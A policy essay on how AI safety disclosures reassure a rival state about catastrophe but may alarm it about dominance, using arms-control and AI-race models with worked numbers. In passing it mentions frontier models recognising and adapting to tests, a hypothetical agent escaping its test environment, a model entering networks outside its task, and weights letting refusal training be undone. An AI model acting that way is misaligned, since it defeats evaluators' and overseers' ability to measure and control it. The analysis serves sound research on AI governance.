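# When AI safety disclosures reassure a rival about catastrophe but alarm it about dominance

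## Two fears about a rival's AI, and what reassures each

A safety disclosure is information that an AI developer or a government releases to show that it handles a powerful AI system with care, such as test results, accounts of how engineers trained the system, and reports of things that went wrong. Developers write these disclosures mostly for readers in their own companies and countries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists policymakers, board members and internal safety teams among the people they reassure, and notes that rules in California, New York and the European Union call for some of this information. Rival governments can read the same documents, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have strong reasons to study what the other publishes.

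A reader of a rival's AI safety disclosures may have two different fears. The fear of catastrophe is that the rival's AI will escape control or cause a disaster nobody intended. The fear of dominance is that the rival will use powerful AI, fully under its control, to coerce others or permanently outmatch them. One person can hold both fears. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, warns of military AI that sets off a conflict by accident and of misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers never intended. He also recalls working, as US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, to keep America ahead in AI so that nobody could use the technology against it.

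Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers in a US–China race: a rival overtakes you, the competition leads to war, or humans lose control of AI. The fear of dominance is the fear of being overtaken, and a state with that fear might resort to war. Both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. Loss of control is new, and it is the fear of catastrophe in its most extreme form.

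The fear of dominance has an extreme form too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls it "trampling", meaning that the United States would use AI to undermine another country's survival. The United States would need a decisive strategic advantage to do this, which is the ability to get its way across every lever of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. It is doubtful that AI could provide one. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that even very advanced AI would not give an attacker high confidence of destroying a well-run nuclear force in a single strike. The defender can use decoys and random movement, and the attacker can never rehearse the strike under real conditions. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, replies in effect that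 this may not matter much, because stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A mistaken belief that a rival is about to gain such a weapon could also bring on an attack.

Disclosures contribute to those beliefs even when a company writes them without government involvement. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. The analysts treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

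### What would calm each fear

An assurance is any statement, disclosure or act meant to convince a rival that it need not fear a given outcome. Proof of care and control reassures a rival that fears catastrophe, even if the system is powerful. The rival wants to know that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour before release, that staff can stop the system, that thieves cannot easily copy it, and that someone reports failures.

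To ease the fear of dominance, the developer or its government has to show that its capabilities or its aims are limited. Patell and Guest describe two ways to do this. A state can try to persuade its rivals that it would not want to trample them, or it can make itself unable to, for instance by building AI that lacks the relevant abilities or refuses to use them even when its operator asks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which studies tamper-resistant processors that could verify what an AI chip has done, makes a related distinction. Under a "balance of power guarantee", no state gets too far ahead. States might cap computing power, share access to leading models or hold a veto over each other's projects. Under a "sovereignty guarantee", a state may pull ahead, but its AI programme must not threaten other states' independence,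 and above all their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie treat both separately from promises about losing control, because an agreement that solved the control problem completely could leave the contest for power as unstable as before.

Readers also have more reason to believe a developer about catastrophe than about dominance. As Rendall and colleagues observe, no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. The developer does not want to lose control either, so their interests roughly align on catastrophe, but they conflict over dominance. A state that plans to dominate others has more to gain from looking restrained than a state with no such plans, because it must avoid a preventive attack until it gains its advantage. Patell and Guest conclude that money spent up front on gestures of restraint proves little, since the aggressor would spend it too. Even sincere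 intentions may not last, because leaders change and a leader's aims may change once overwhelming power comes within reach.

Another reason limited capability is hard to prove is that the rival must believe both that no known system could or would help to dominate it and that no unknown system exists. A developer can demonstrate care by showing the tests it ran, but to demonstrate limits it must show that there is no undisclosed system, which may mean accounting for a whole country's data centres.

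### What a rival can take from a disclosure

Collateral information is anything an observer learns beyond what the discloser meant to establish. In a safety disclosure, this is information about how capable the system is, what its owner intends, or how to build something similar.

Test results often show capability directly. Judging intentions takes more guesswork, which a rival bases on choices such as which abilities the developer tested, whom it gave early access, and what it held back. Mueller warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find some word or act that fits their existing suspicions, and that they go by acts when words and acts disagree.

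Technical information that helps a rival build a better system is a knowledge spillover. It harms the discloser by shrinking its lead, and it gives the rival, if anything, less reason to fear being outmatched. News of great capability or hostile intent may reveal no technique at all and still alarm everyone who reads it. Developers therefore have two separate reasons to keep quiet, and a measure that addresses one may not address the other. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, holds that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially where other systems have already shown the same risks. That seems right about methods, but a single general sentence can be enough to tell a rival what a model can do.

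Three kinds of disclosure matter most, and they carry this collateral information in different proportions: evaluation results, training details and incident reports.

Developers usually publish evaluation results in a system card, which reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Rivals care about the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do seriously harmful things, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. These evaluations can establish that a model has a dangerous ability far more firmly than they can establish that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may have had poor instructions or recognised the test. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A reader who fears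 dominance would like to see evidence that the ability is missing, which is harder for an evaluation to provide.

Training details cover the data, computing power and methods behind a model, including the methods that make it safe. They have the largest spillover, which depends heavily on how detailed the disclosure is. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of what companies might tell outside evaluators about safeguards, from a high-level list of safety mechanisms to filter thresholds, safety training data and the inner workings of the classifiers that screen requests. With the fullest disclosure, evaluators can test whether the safeguards hold, but an attacker who obtained the same material would know what to get round.

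An incident report shows that controls failed, but also that the developer noticed and was willing to admit it. If an AI agent broke out of its test environment, the report is also evidence of the agent's skill. A rival may not believe the report, however. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government that announced sophisticated "rogue" behaviour, without a way for others to check, might look as if it were trying to trick its rivals into excessive caution.

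### One announcement, two readers

Suppose an American company announces that it will withhold its newest model from the public because the model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. (Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was similar.) Two officials in Beijing read the news. One works on AI accidents, and the other defends the country's networks.

The accident official is fairly pleased. The company tested for a dangerous ability before release, found it, said so and gave up sales, which a careless company would probably not have done. The model still exists, and the company's own staff presumably use it, so she wonders whether someone could steal it or whether it could act by itself inside the company's systems. But she now thinks a disaster is less likely than she did the day before.

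Her colleague learns that an American company has a tool for breaking into software that his country runs. He may discount the claim a little, since AI companies have commercial reasons to talk up their systems, but he cannot safely dismiss it. The decision to withhold the model, which did most to calm the accident official, worries him most. His engineers cannot use the model to find and repair flaws, while the company can, and perhaps the US government can too. The government already buys from such firms, and Patell and Guest mention military AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. He does gain a little from the announcement, since knowing that such a model is possible helps a laboratory decide where to spend its money.

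How alarmed a Chinese official should be by the announcement depends on how long he expects the American lead to last. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that limited monitoring between Washington and Beijing is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will become durable, and that beliefs about how decisive the race is can change whether disclosure reassures or destabilises. An official who expects Chinese laboratories to catch up within a year can treat the announcement as early notice to start repairing software, but one who expects the American lead to become permanent may see it as a threat.

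Now suppose the company says nothing. To use made-up numbers, say the accident official sees a 50 per cent chance that the company is careful, and expects a careful company to publish its test results 80 per cent of the time and a careless one 20 per cent of the time. Silence then lowers her estimate to 20 per cent. Her colleague starts with a 30 per cent chance that the company has a flaw-finding model, and thinks a company with such a model would announce it half the time. Silence lowers his estimate to about 18 per cent, whereas an announcement would have raised it close to certainty.

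So silence hurts the company with the accident official and helps it with the network official, but both effects depend on what the officials expect. If the network official believes that no company would admit to such a model, he learns nothing from silence and his estimate stays at 30 per cent. The benefit also lasts only as long as the secret does. If he hears of the model later from a spy, or from an intrusion into his own networks, he learns both that the weapon exists and that the company hid it. Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is the main source of danger, worse than the arrival of powerful AI itself. The accident official has a general reason to assume the worst about a silent developer, since competition is already pushing companies to cut corners on safety, as Miles Brundage argues in the same volume.

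### Why better control can worsen the fear of dominance

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain in *Misalignment or misuse?* why progress in controlling AI may not ease both fears at once. People, including would-be dictators, cannot carry out their plans with an AI they do not control. Alignment, in the narrow technical sense of getting a system to try to do what its designers or users want, removes that obstacle. Their argument concerns hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work, though they allow that today's systems may present a milder version of the same trade-off.

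Suppose an early version of the flaw-finding model breaks into nine targets out of ten, but in one run out of five it also enters networks that nobody told it to touch. A sensible commander would hesitate to use it against a nuclear-armed state, because an accidental intrusion into a missile-warning system could start a war. The company's engineers then reduce these unintended intrusions to one run in a thousand, without making the model any better at breaking in, and publish the figure in a system card. This is excellent news for the accident official, but it worries her colleague, because the model's owner can now use it against chosen targets with much less risk of hitting others.

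Some kinds of control would in principle serve both officials. An AI that refused to attack other countries, no matter who ordered it to, would be less dangerous and also less useful for conquest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment need not increase the risk of misuse, although they judge that many current techniques plausibly do. But it would be hard to convince a rival that the AI would refuse. A model's owner normally holds its weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. Patell and Guest note that developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and that anyone who holds the weights can undo the training behind those refusals at little expense.

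A rival might still prefer a well-controlled arsenal to a badly controlled one. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a precedent for sharing solutions to the alignment problem, which they think would signal cooperative intentions. The precedent is good but limited. These devices restrict who can use a warhead without changing its explosive power, while alignment also makes an AI system better at doing what its authorised users ask.

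### What the evidence has to settle

Much therefore depends on two amounts that cannot be determined by argument alone: how much a disclosure meant to reassure a rival about catastrophe reduces that fear, and how much it increases the rival's fear of dominance. It also matters whether the developer can change the form of the disclosure to get more of the first effect and less of the second.

Formal theory can identify the conditions under which a bargain exists. Its central idea here is the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also reveal information that weakens the monitored side. Governments have faced this choice with their survival at stake, but the historical cases are few and involved different technologies. Daley draws lessons for AI from the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks but limits the analogy to method. Some Cold War agreements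 rested partly on both sides accepting parity, and a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

Reactions to real AI disclosures in 2025 and 2026 involve the relevant technology and governments, but officials may not say in public what they believe, and nobody can observe how they would have reacted if nothing had been disclosed. Experiments can make that comparison by giving similar readers different disclosures, though the readers are rarely people who decide on war and peace. Technical tests can measure how much information a given method of proof leaks, but we need the other kinds of evidence to judge whether a suspicious minister would believe the proof.

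## Arms-control theory: how much monitoring a state can accept

Arms races waste money in much the way wars do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output. Two states could in principle negotiate the settlement that their weapons would eventually bring about, leave the weapons unbuilt and share the savings, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can let inspectors in, and inspectors with enough access would notice the cheating. It does not explain why a state that is willing to comply would turn them away.

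One formal model of bargaining incorporates the transparency–security trade-off. It separates how much an observer must see to be reassured from how much a state can reveal without endangering itself.

### How the bargaining works

One state, the monitor, worries that another, the armer, will build a new weapon. In every period they have something to divide that is worth 1 in total, such as territory or influence. Both care somewhat less about the future than about the present, so a gain one period away counts for only a fraction δ of the same gain now. A period then goes like this:

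1. The monitor either offers a division or takes a costly action that ends the bargaining. The action might be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The armer decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
3. An armer that has accepted decides, out of sight, whether to invest in the weapon. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone learns of a success at once.
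4. The monitor receives a signal about what the armer did. If the armer invested, the signal shows it with probability τc when the armer is closed, and with a higher probability, τo, when the armer is open. There are no false alarms.

Each state also has a conflict value, which is what it expects to get if the bargaining ends in a war or an arms race. The weapon raises the armer's conflict value and lowers the monitor's. Openness can lower the armer's and raise the monitor's, because inspectors may recruit informants, help to organise a coup or identify targets, and even an honest written report may let a clever reader infer what its writers left out. The trade-off in the model comes entirely from this collateral information.

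If the two sides make no deal, the armer invests in weapons and stays closed to monitoring, and the monitor either tolerates this or fights. Coe and Vaynman show in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the armer stays closed only because openness would leave it weaker in a conflict. Both sides already know that it will invest, so it isn't trying to hide the weapons programme, and in the model its secrecy is poor evidence of what it intends.

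Under a deal, the armer stays unarmed and the monitor offers it a larger share in return. If the monitor detects cheating, it withdraws this reward, either by fighting or by going back to how both sides would behave without a deal.

### A minimum and a maximum of openness

For the deal to hold, the armer must expect to lose more by cheating than it would gain. This transparency requirement sets a minimum chance of detection, which is higher when the armer could finish the weapon quickly or would gain a lot from it. A state with nuclear expertise that has promised to own no warheads needs closer monitoring than one that has promised to stop at a hundred, because going from none to a few changes the balance of power far more than adding a few to a hundred.

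Under the security requirement, the monitor must also keep its side of the deal. If openness reveals enough about the armer's bases, factories or internal politics, the monitor may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by complying. This sets a maximum level of openness, which the armer refuses to exceed because the monitor cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned.

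Coe and Vaynman draw three corollaries. If the monitor can already see well enough with its own satellites and spies, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. If it can't see well enough, but openness would not change how either side fared in a conflict, some level of openness will always support a deal, and monitoring need not be perfect. If openness would change how they fared, they can make a deal that relies on it only when the minimum openness needed to verify compliance is less than the maximum the monitored side can safely accept.

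Surprisingly, harmless openness is always enough for a deal in this model, however decisive the weapon. Suppose the armer could gain an overwhelming capability in months and the monitor could respond only slowly. Under perfect monitoring, an armer that broke the deal would be no better off than without one. It would arm quickly, and the monitor would know at once and respond as slowly as before. The deal leaves neither side worse placed for a fight, and while it lasts, the armer saves the expense of arming and the monitor saves the expense of reacting. So even an extreme fear of dominance does not rule out an agreement. The obstacle is that the monitor cannot check on the armer without learning something it could use against the armer.

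### A worked case

An invented example shows how the minimum and maximum interact. Suppose δ is 0.9, so everything the two states will ever divide is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. Investing costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. The monitor cannot detect investment by a closed armer (τc = 0). In a conflict, the monitor would get 5, the armer would get 3, and the fighting would destroy the other 2. An armer that already had the weapon would get 8. With these values, the monitor would fight rather than let the armer arm, so without a deal the monitor also gets 5 and the armer 3.

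An open deal has to meet two conditions. Cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(N − P)

Here τ is the chance of detection under openness, N is the armer's value once armed, and P is what it gets as punishment. S is the surplus, which is what remains of the total after both sides receive their punishment values. The left side of the inequality is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

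The total must also be large enough to stop both sides from walking out:

1 + δM − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the monitor would get by attacking while the armer is open, and C is what the armer gets with no deal.

If openness has no side effects, the surplus is 10 − 5 − 3 = 2, the condition on cheating becomes 0.36 + 1.44τ ≥ 0.8, and the condition on walking out becomes 9 ≤ 10. A deal then works if the monitor would detect a secret investment at least 31 per cent of the time. If openness instead raises the monitor's conflict value by 0.5τ and leaves the armer's at 3, the monitor has slightly more to gain by attacking. This leaves less surplus to reward the armer, so the minimum detection rate rises to 36 per cent. Every higher rate also works, up to 100 per cent.

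If openness instead raises the monitor's value by 8τ, the condition on walking out limits τ to about 14 per cent. The monitor would need 31 per cent even if openness did the armer no harm, so no deal is possible. On these numbers, that is true whenever openness adds more than about 1.2τ.

A less powerful weapon can make agreement harder. If the weapon raised the armer's value only to 6.5, the monitor would tolerate the arming rather than fight, and without a deal the two sides would end up with about 5.8 and 3.8. A deal would save only the expected cost of the investment, roughly 0.36. The armer would risk at most 0.32 to gain 0.38. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile even if detection were certain, because one attempt in five succeeds before the monitor can react.

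This seems to contradict the result that harmless openness is always enough. Coe and Vaynman avoid the problem by assuming short periods, so that a state that arms can achieve very little before the monitor responds. Cutting each period here to a tenth of its length, and scaling the costs, chances and discounting to match, makes a deal possible again. The assumption matters for AI because even perfect information would come too late if a state could train and copy a decisive system faster than its rival could respond.

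### Where AI computing clusters fall

The steepness of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how engineers develop it, where armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert civilian equipment to military use. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by the range of jobs it does and the cost of each additional unit.

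In the model, poor distinguishability raises the minimum openness needed, because the monitor must look more closely to identify what it sees. An inspector examining a deeply integrated technology will also see many other things, which lowers the maximum openness a state will accept. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 armament technologies as high or low on each property, dividing some into periods to reflect changes over time, and compared the ratings with the record of negotiations.

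| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspectors could learn too much, but states can often manage with intelligence or restricted visits (warships, aircraft) |
| Military version hard to tell apart | Close inspection is necessary, and states can tolerate it (production of nuclear material) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970) |

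Long-range rockets are a useful case because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet military was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while larger space rockets were launched from well-known sites, and American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections. Better satellites may also have made missiles and space rockets easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets themselves mattered more, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the change to differences between the two types.

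The sample is small for such a general theory, with two cases in the most favourable group and five in the dead zone, and the ratings depend on judgment. The pattern is still suggestive, and even the one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell what it is for, and that access could expose much else. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, as well as technologies that only enhance other weapons, so they do not directly cover the computing clusters used to train AI. Vaynman and Volpe note, however, that most of what they excluded would count as hard to distinguish and deeply integrated.

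Computing clusters are somewhat better suited to arms control than that suggests. Daley places them between missile silos, which are large and fixed, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological agent. A large cluster is hard to hide because thousands of advanced chips need a great deal of power and cooling, but it is much harder to see what the chips are computing. A limit on the number of large clusters might therefore resemble a limit on warships, while a limit on their use would be closer to the dead zone.

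Clusters are highly integrated, since one site may serve scientific research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check a single training run, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic records and workload details. Daley points out that these could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

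A state's political system also affects how much it gives away by admitting inspectors. A country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, gives away less than one that conceals more and runs such sites through its military. The United States would therefore probably give away less than China, although American laboratories now have military customers too. Low exposure on one side would not help much, because in Coe and Vaynman's extended model, where both states can arm and monitor, a trade-off that is too severe for either state prevents a deal.

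### How doubts and demands feed each other

Daley argues that with AI, the minimum and the maximum will change while the two sides bargain, whereas the basic model treats them as fixed. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Suppose China fears that the monitoring will help American spies, and restricts the data it hands over. The United States is then less sure that China has declared everything. Opponents of the agreement in Washington cite this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which would require more intrusive monitoring and give China more reason to fear spying than before.

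Better monitoring technology does not clearly help. Software that can spot an undeclared run can also extract secrets from data that look harmless. For example, a series of summary reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable the country's computing is. The monitored state also has to allow for what its rival's future systems could extract from data collected today. In the worked case, better analysis would raise the chance of detection for any given amount of access, but it would also raise the monitor's conflict value, and the combined effect could close the window.

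Scholars disagree about whether safer monitoring would overcome domestic opposition to an agreement. Coe and Vaynman hold that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off is usually severe. If intrusive monitoring were safe, governments would accept enough of it to satisfy the hawks. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, regards the standard of proof as a political choice, as it was when Washington and Moscow haggled over the number of test-ban inspections in 1963. On this view, even harmless monitoring might never be enough, because an opponent can always describe another way to cheat. That seems closer to how legislatures behave. However, Daley argues that there is a feedback loop of growing demands without measuring it, and it need not continue forever. If each new demand for access were smaller than the last, the two sides could still settle.

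His main remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report. They call the trade-off "the central political challenge" for some of the agreements they examine. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. Under these conditions, they judge that states could not verify rules for data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification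 for AI-enabled weapons even then.

An ideal system would prove that every computation had followed the rules and reveal nothing else, which would remove the trade-off. Harack and colleagues do not expect to reach that ideal, though they think cryptography and specialised hardware could come close. They also suggest the much simpler step of building AI facilities away from advanced military equipment, so that a later inspection exposes less.

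Vaynman and Volpe, by contrast, describe the obstacles to controlling AI as insurmountable. Much of their disagreement with Harack and colleagues is about what an inspector would have to examine. Vaynman and Volpe assume a foreign official must see the inner workings of the system, while Harack and colleagues envisage machines, checked beforehand by both states, that examine the computation and report only whether it followed the rules. The second account better describes what a data-centre agreement would need, but states have yet to build such machines. Where they cannot, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, which would make violations visible, but only after the damage was done.

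### Disclosure without a limit

All of this work concerns states that have made an agreement and want to show they are keeping it. But most AI safety disclosures, such as system cards, come from companies that have made no promise to a foreign government about how capable their models will be, so a foreign reader has no violation to look for. The company also gets no concession in return for its openness, whereas the armer does. Customers, investors or regulators at home may reward the company, but its own government bears much of the resulting loss of security and gets nothing from the rival in return.

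Publication is also harder to undo than inspection, because a state cannot recall a published document. An arming state that regrets admitting inspectors can shut them out again, and Coe and Vaynman assume that its prospects in a conflict then return to what they were. Among the agreements that Harack and colleagues assess, the closest to a safety disclosure is a promise to share knowledge of AI risks. They judge that states could already verify such sharing, provided the sender can tolerate the risk that others will misuse what they learn. Five years of technical work would not remove that condition. This suggests that a state can accept less openness in a public document than in an inspection it can end.

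The minimum transparency needed to reassure a rival may also be lower, at least for the fear of catastrophe. That minimum is high when the armer has much to gain by cheating. Developers share their rivals' interest in keeping AI under control, so showing reasonable care should require less intrusive evidence than showing that a state is not preparing to dominate. This inference goes largely beyond the model, in which the monitor fears only that the armer will succeed.

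The idea of nearby secrets applies well to AI safety disclosures. The danger of an inspection depends on what else is in the building, and the danger of a document depends on what else a reader can work out from the facts that show care. An account of who has the authority to shut a system down, or how quickly staff must report an accident, reveals little that a rival could use. A table of scores on hacking tests may be good evidence of careful testing, but the same scores are also evidence of the system's capability.

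The model fits AI disclosures least well in its treatment of collateral information, which it assumes makes the monitor stronger. In the model, both sides already know how quickly the armer could succeed and how much the weapon would be worth, so openness cannot reveal that the armer is more dangerous than the monitor had thought, but AI disclosures can. In the worked case where openness adds 0.5τ, suppose a disclosure persuades the monitor that an attempt to arm would succeed 30 per cent of the time rather than 20. The minimum chance of detection then rises from 36 per cent to about 82 per cent. The size of the increase depends on the invented numbers, but its direction follows from the transparency requirement, since a rival that could arm faster needs closer watching.

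## Models of races and of silence: what rivals do with what they learn

The arms-control model assumes that each side knows how capable the other is. Models of technology races let that knowledge vary, to show how much safety rivals give up once they learn how close they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race, which often becomes more dangerous when the competitors know more about each other, even if nobody learns anything that would help to build a better system.

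### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and only its AI matters. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

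In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster corresponds to the fear of catastrophe. Enmity corresponds roughly to the fear of dominance, since it measures how much a team loses when a rival wins with an AI that does exactly what the rival wants.

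Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. They thought the first condition described AI research in 2013 quite well, because laboratories knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was.

The case with two teams and full information is easy to derive. Call the gap in capability Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake only by being less careful than the leader by more than the gap, so its own safety must be below s − Δ. That is also the most it can expect from winning. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as

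s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader raised its safety to, say, 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3. It would prefer that roughly 30 per cent chance of success to the leader's victory, which is worth nothing to it. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8. The laggard now expects a payoff of 0.6 from staying behind and slightly less from overtaking, so it doesn't try to overtake.

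Suppose a disclosure leaves the gap at 0.2 but raises the rivals' enmity from 0.25 to 0.5. Under this result, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster triples. A disclosure meant to show care can therefore make a catastrophe more likely if it makes rivals fear the developer's dominance and the developer then has to hurry.

### Narrow gaps and wide ones

A race in which each team knows only its own capability gives a baseline for judging the effect of revealing the gap. With two teams and an enmity of e, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5, because it has to guard against an average rival.

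If both teams can see the gap and the rival's capability is 0.8, the leader learns that it is only 0.2 ahead and cuts its safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. If the rival's capability is 0.2, the leader learns that it is 0.8 ahead and raises its safety to 0.8, which lowers the chance to 20 per cent. At this level of enmity, revealing the gap increases the danger whenever the rival has more than half the leader's capability.

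Whether openness is dangerous on average depends on how hostile the teams are and how much their capabilities vary. Putting two sets of numbers into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| | Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 50% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 78% |
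| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capability, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead does not know whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. In the right-hand column, skill varies so little that recklessness largely decides the race. A team that knows only its own capability then takes large risks, and even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only a third. Knowing the gap between teams makes this race safer, because a leader that knows it is ahead can take more care.

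For the United States and China, the model suggests that an American disclosure revealing a lead of a few months would be more dangerous than one revealing a lead of several years. But a laggard in this model can only race or give up. It cannot steal the leader's work, sabotage its data centres or start a war, which are the responses to worry about when a state believes a rival is about to gain a permanent lead. A wide gap may therefore be more dangerous in reality, even though it makes the race safer in the model. The model also caps enmity at 1, which excludes a government that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

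Other race models disagree even on the narrower point. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which examines when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarizes this line of work as finding that a larger gap means more risk when hostility is high. A wide gap is therefore not reassuring without some idea of how hostile the rivals are.

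### What changes when luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the earlier model, including the random capabilities, the enmity and the trade of safety for speed, but limit it to two states. Their main change is that the state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. Its chance of winning depends on the size of its lead and on a number m, which they call the decisiveness of the race. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

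e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant and no longer enmity. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit the leader always wins, and the result is Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Whether openness makes a race more dangerous depends on how much luck affects who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that when decisiveness is high, so that luck matters little, a race with high enmity and sufficiently varied capabilities is more dangerous if both states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When decisiveness is lower, the race is more dangerous if each state knows only its own. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, this change occurs at a decisiveness (m) of about 6. Throughout, a race in which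 neither state knows any capabilities, even its own, is at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

The reversal happens because the danger has a different source in each condition. When capabilities are public, it comes from nearly equal rivals who each think a small cut in safety will win the race. Once luck matters more, the cut improves their chances much less, and both quickly become more careful. The danger under private capabilities comes from weak states that gamble because they suspect they are behind. A little more luck hardly changes their calculation, so they keep gambling.

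Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. That version is closer to the present situation, in which both countries run powerful systems.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with cases from the Cold War. They treat Sputnik as an example of a narrow gap made public. The Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, and the United States, which had not been rushing, put up its own satellite four months later. Their example of a wide gap hidden from view is long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, the United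 States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up.

The missile case suggests that a government may assume the worst about a rival it cannot see. But it is weaker evidence for the model, because the number of missiles increased, whereas the model is about how carefully states develop a technology. The Soviet Union was also boasting rather than keeping quiet.

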